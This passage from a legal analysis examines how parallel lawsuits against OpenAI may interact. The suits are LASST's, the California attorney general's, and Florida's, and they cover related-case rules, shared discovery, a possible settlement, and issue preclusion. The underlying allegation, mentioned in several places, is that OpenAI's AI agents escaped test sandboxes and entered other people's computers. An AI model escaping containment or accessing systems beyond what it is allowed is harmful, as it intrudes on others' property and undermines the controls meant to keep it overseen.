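Three of the four cases are in San Francisco Superior Court. California's court rules require lawyers to tell the court about related cases, meaning ones that arise from the same events or would make two judges do much of the same work. The judge with the earliest case normally decides whether to take the others. LASST sued before the other two plaintiffs, so the judge in its case may make that decision.

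LASST's suit and the state's clearly overlap. The nonprofits' suit is less certain to go before the same judge, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX would probably object to sharing one with two cases about OpenAI's agents. Even if one judge took all three suits, they could remain separate cases with separate trials.

If one judge heard both cases, OpenAI would avoid contradictory orders, but LASST's case could be delayed. OpenAI might ask the judge to pause it until the state's case ends, arguing that the state can seek everything LASST wants and has no difficulty establishing standing. LASST would reply that it sued first and that the state might settle without getting a ruling.

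The federal courts can gather similar cases from around the country before one judge, but Florida and the eight other states sued in their own courts. Their cases can't join those in federal court unless OpenAI first gets each one moved there, and it has already failed to do that in Florida.

#### Shared evidence

LASST may benefit most from what the state discovers. Bonta has more lawyers than LASST, and his investigators have been asking OpenAI about its agents since at least September. LASST lacks proof of knowledge, and the internal messages about the decision to resume testing on 7 July might provide it if Bonta obtained them.

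LASST wouldn't get those messages automatically. State law restricts what officials may reveal from an investigation, and judges often limit the use of confidential documents to the case in which a party produced them. But LASST could ask OpenAI for the same documents, and OpenAI would find it hard to argue that collecting them was too much trouble after it had already collected them for the state. A judge handling both cases could also let the lawyers share them.

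OpenAI will have to take consistent positions in every court. If it told the Florida judge that its new controls had solved the problem, the plaintiffs in San Francisco could quote that statement as soon as another agent escaped.

#### A settlement with the state

The state's suit could also make LASST's injunction unnecessary. Suppose that in 2027 OpenAI agreed to monitor every high-risk test, let an auditor inspect its logs, and report intrusions within three days. If a judge made that agreement a court order, LASST would have trouble explaining what its own injunction would add. The order would reduce the risk of another breach, and a judge who thought the remaining risk was small would have little reason to grant LASST's injunction.

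A settlement is quite plausible. Bonta negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring instead of going to court, and both sides have reasons to do so again. OpenAI would avoid a trial about what its staff knew, and the state could get detailed rules for testing without persuading a judge to write them.

The agreement would not bind LASST, because LASST is not a party to the state's case. In *People v. Pacific Land Research* (1977), the California Supreme Court described a UCL suit by the attorney general as law enforcement for the public, not a class action on behalf of private plaintiffs. LASST could therefore continue its suit, and would have good reason to if the settlement imposed a fine but did not change the testing. Its attorneys' fees would be at greater risk, because to recover them it would have to show that its work had achieved something for the public that the state's lawyers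 had not.

LASST's lawsuit does not bind the state either. If the San Francisco judge decided that LASST's staff time was not a real loss, or if LASST settled for a weak promise, Bonta could continue as before.

#### One ruling guiding another

A victory for the state could establish some facts for LASST. Since *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942), California courts have allowed someone who took no part in an earlier case to hold the loser to what the court decided, if doing so is fair. If a judge found after a trial that OpenAI's staff knew agents were entering other people's computers, OpenAI might be unable to dispute that point against LASST. If the state lost, LASST could still try to prove it, because LASST had no chance to do so in the state's case. A settlement would establish no facts for LASST's case, because the judge would not have decided what happened.

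The state might also win on grounds that would not help LASST. For example, a ruling that OpenAI had misled the public about its sandboxes would not establish whether OpenAI knowingly caused a break-in. LASST would benefit much more from a ruling that the testing itself was unfair, particularly if an appeals court upheld it in a published decision and chose among the competing definitions of "unfair".

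Florida's motion may produce a ruling sooner than any of the San Francisco cases. That ruling would not bind a California judge, and its effect on LASST would depend on the Florida judge's reasons. If the judge refused to halt the development of new models because the request was too broad, LASST could point out that its own request is far narrower. If the judge refused because OpenAI had already brought its agents under control, that would be a bigger problem for LASST.
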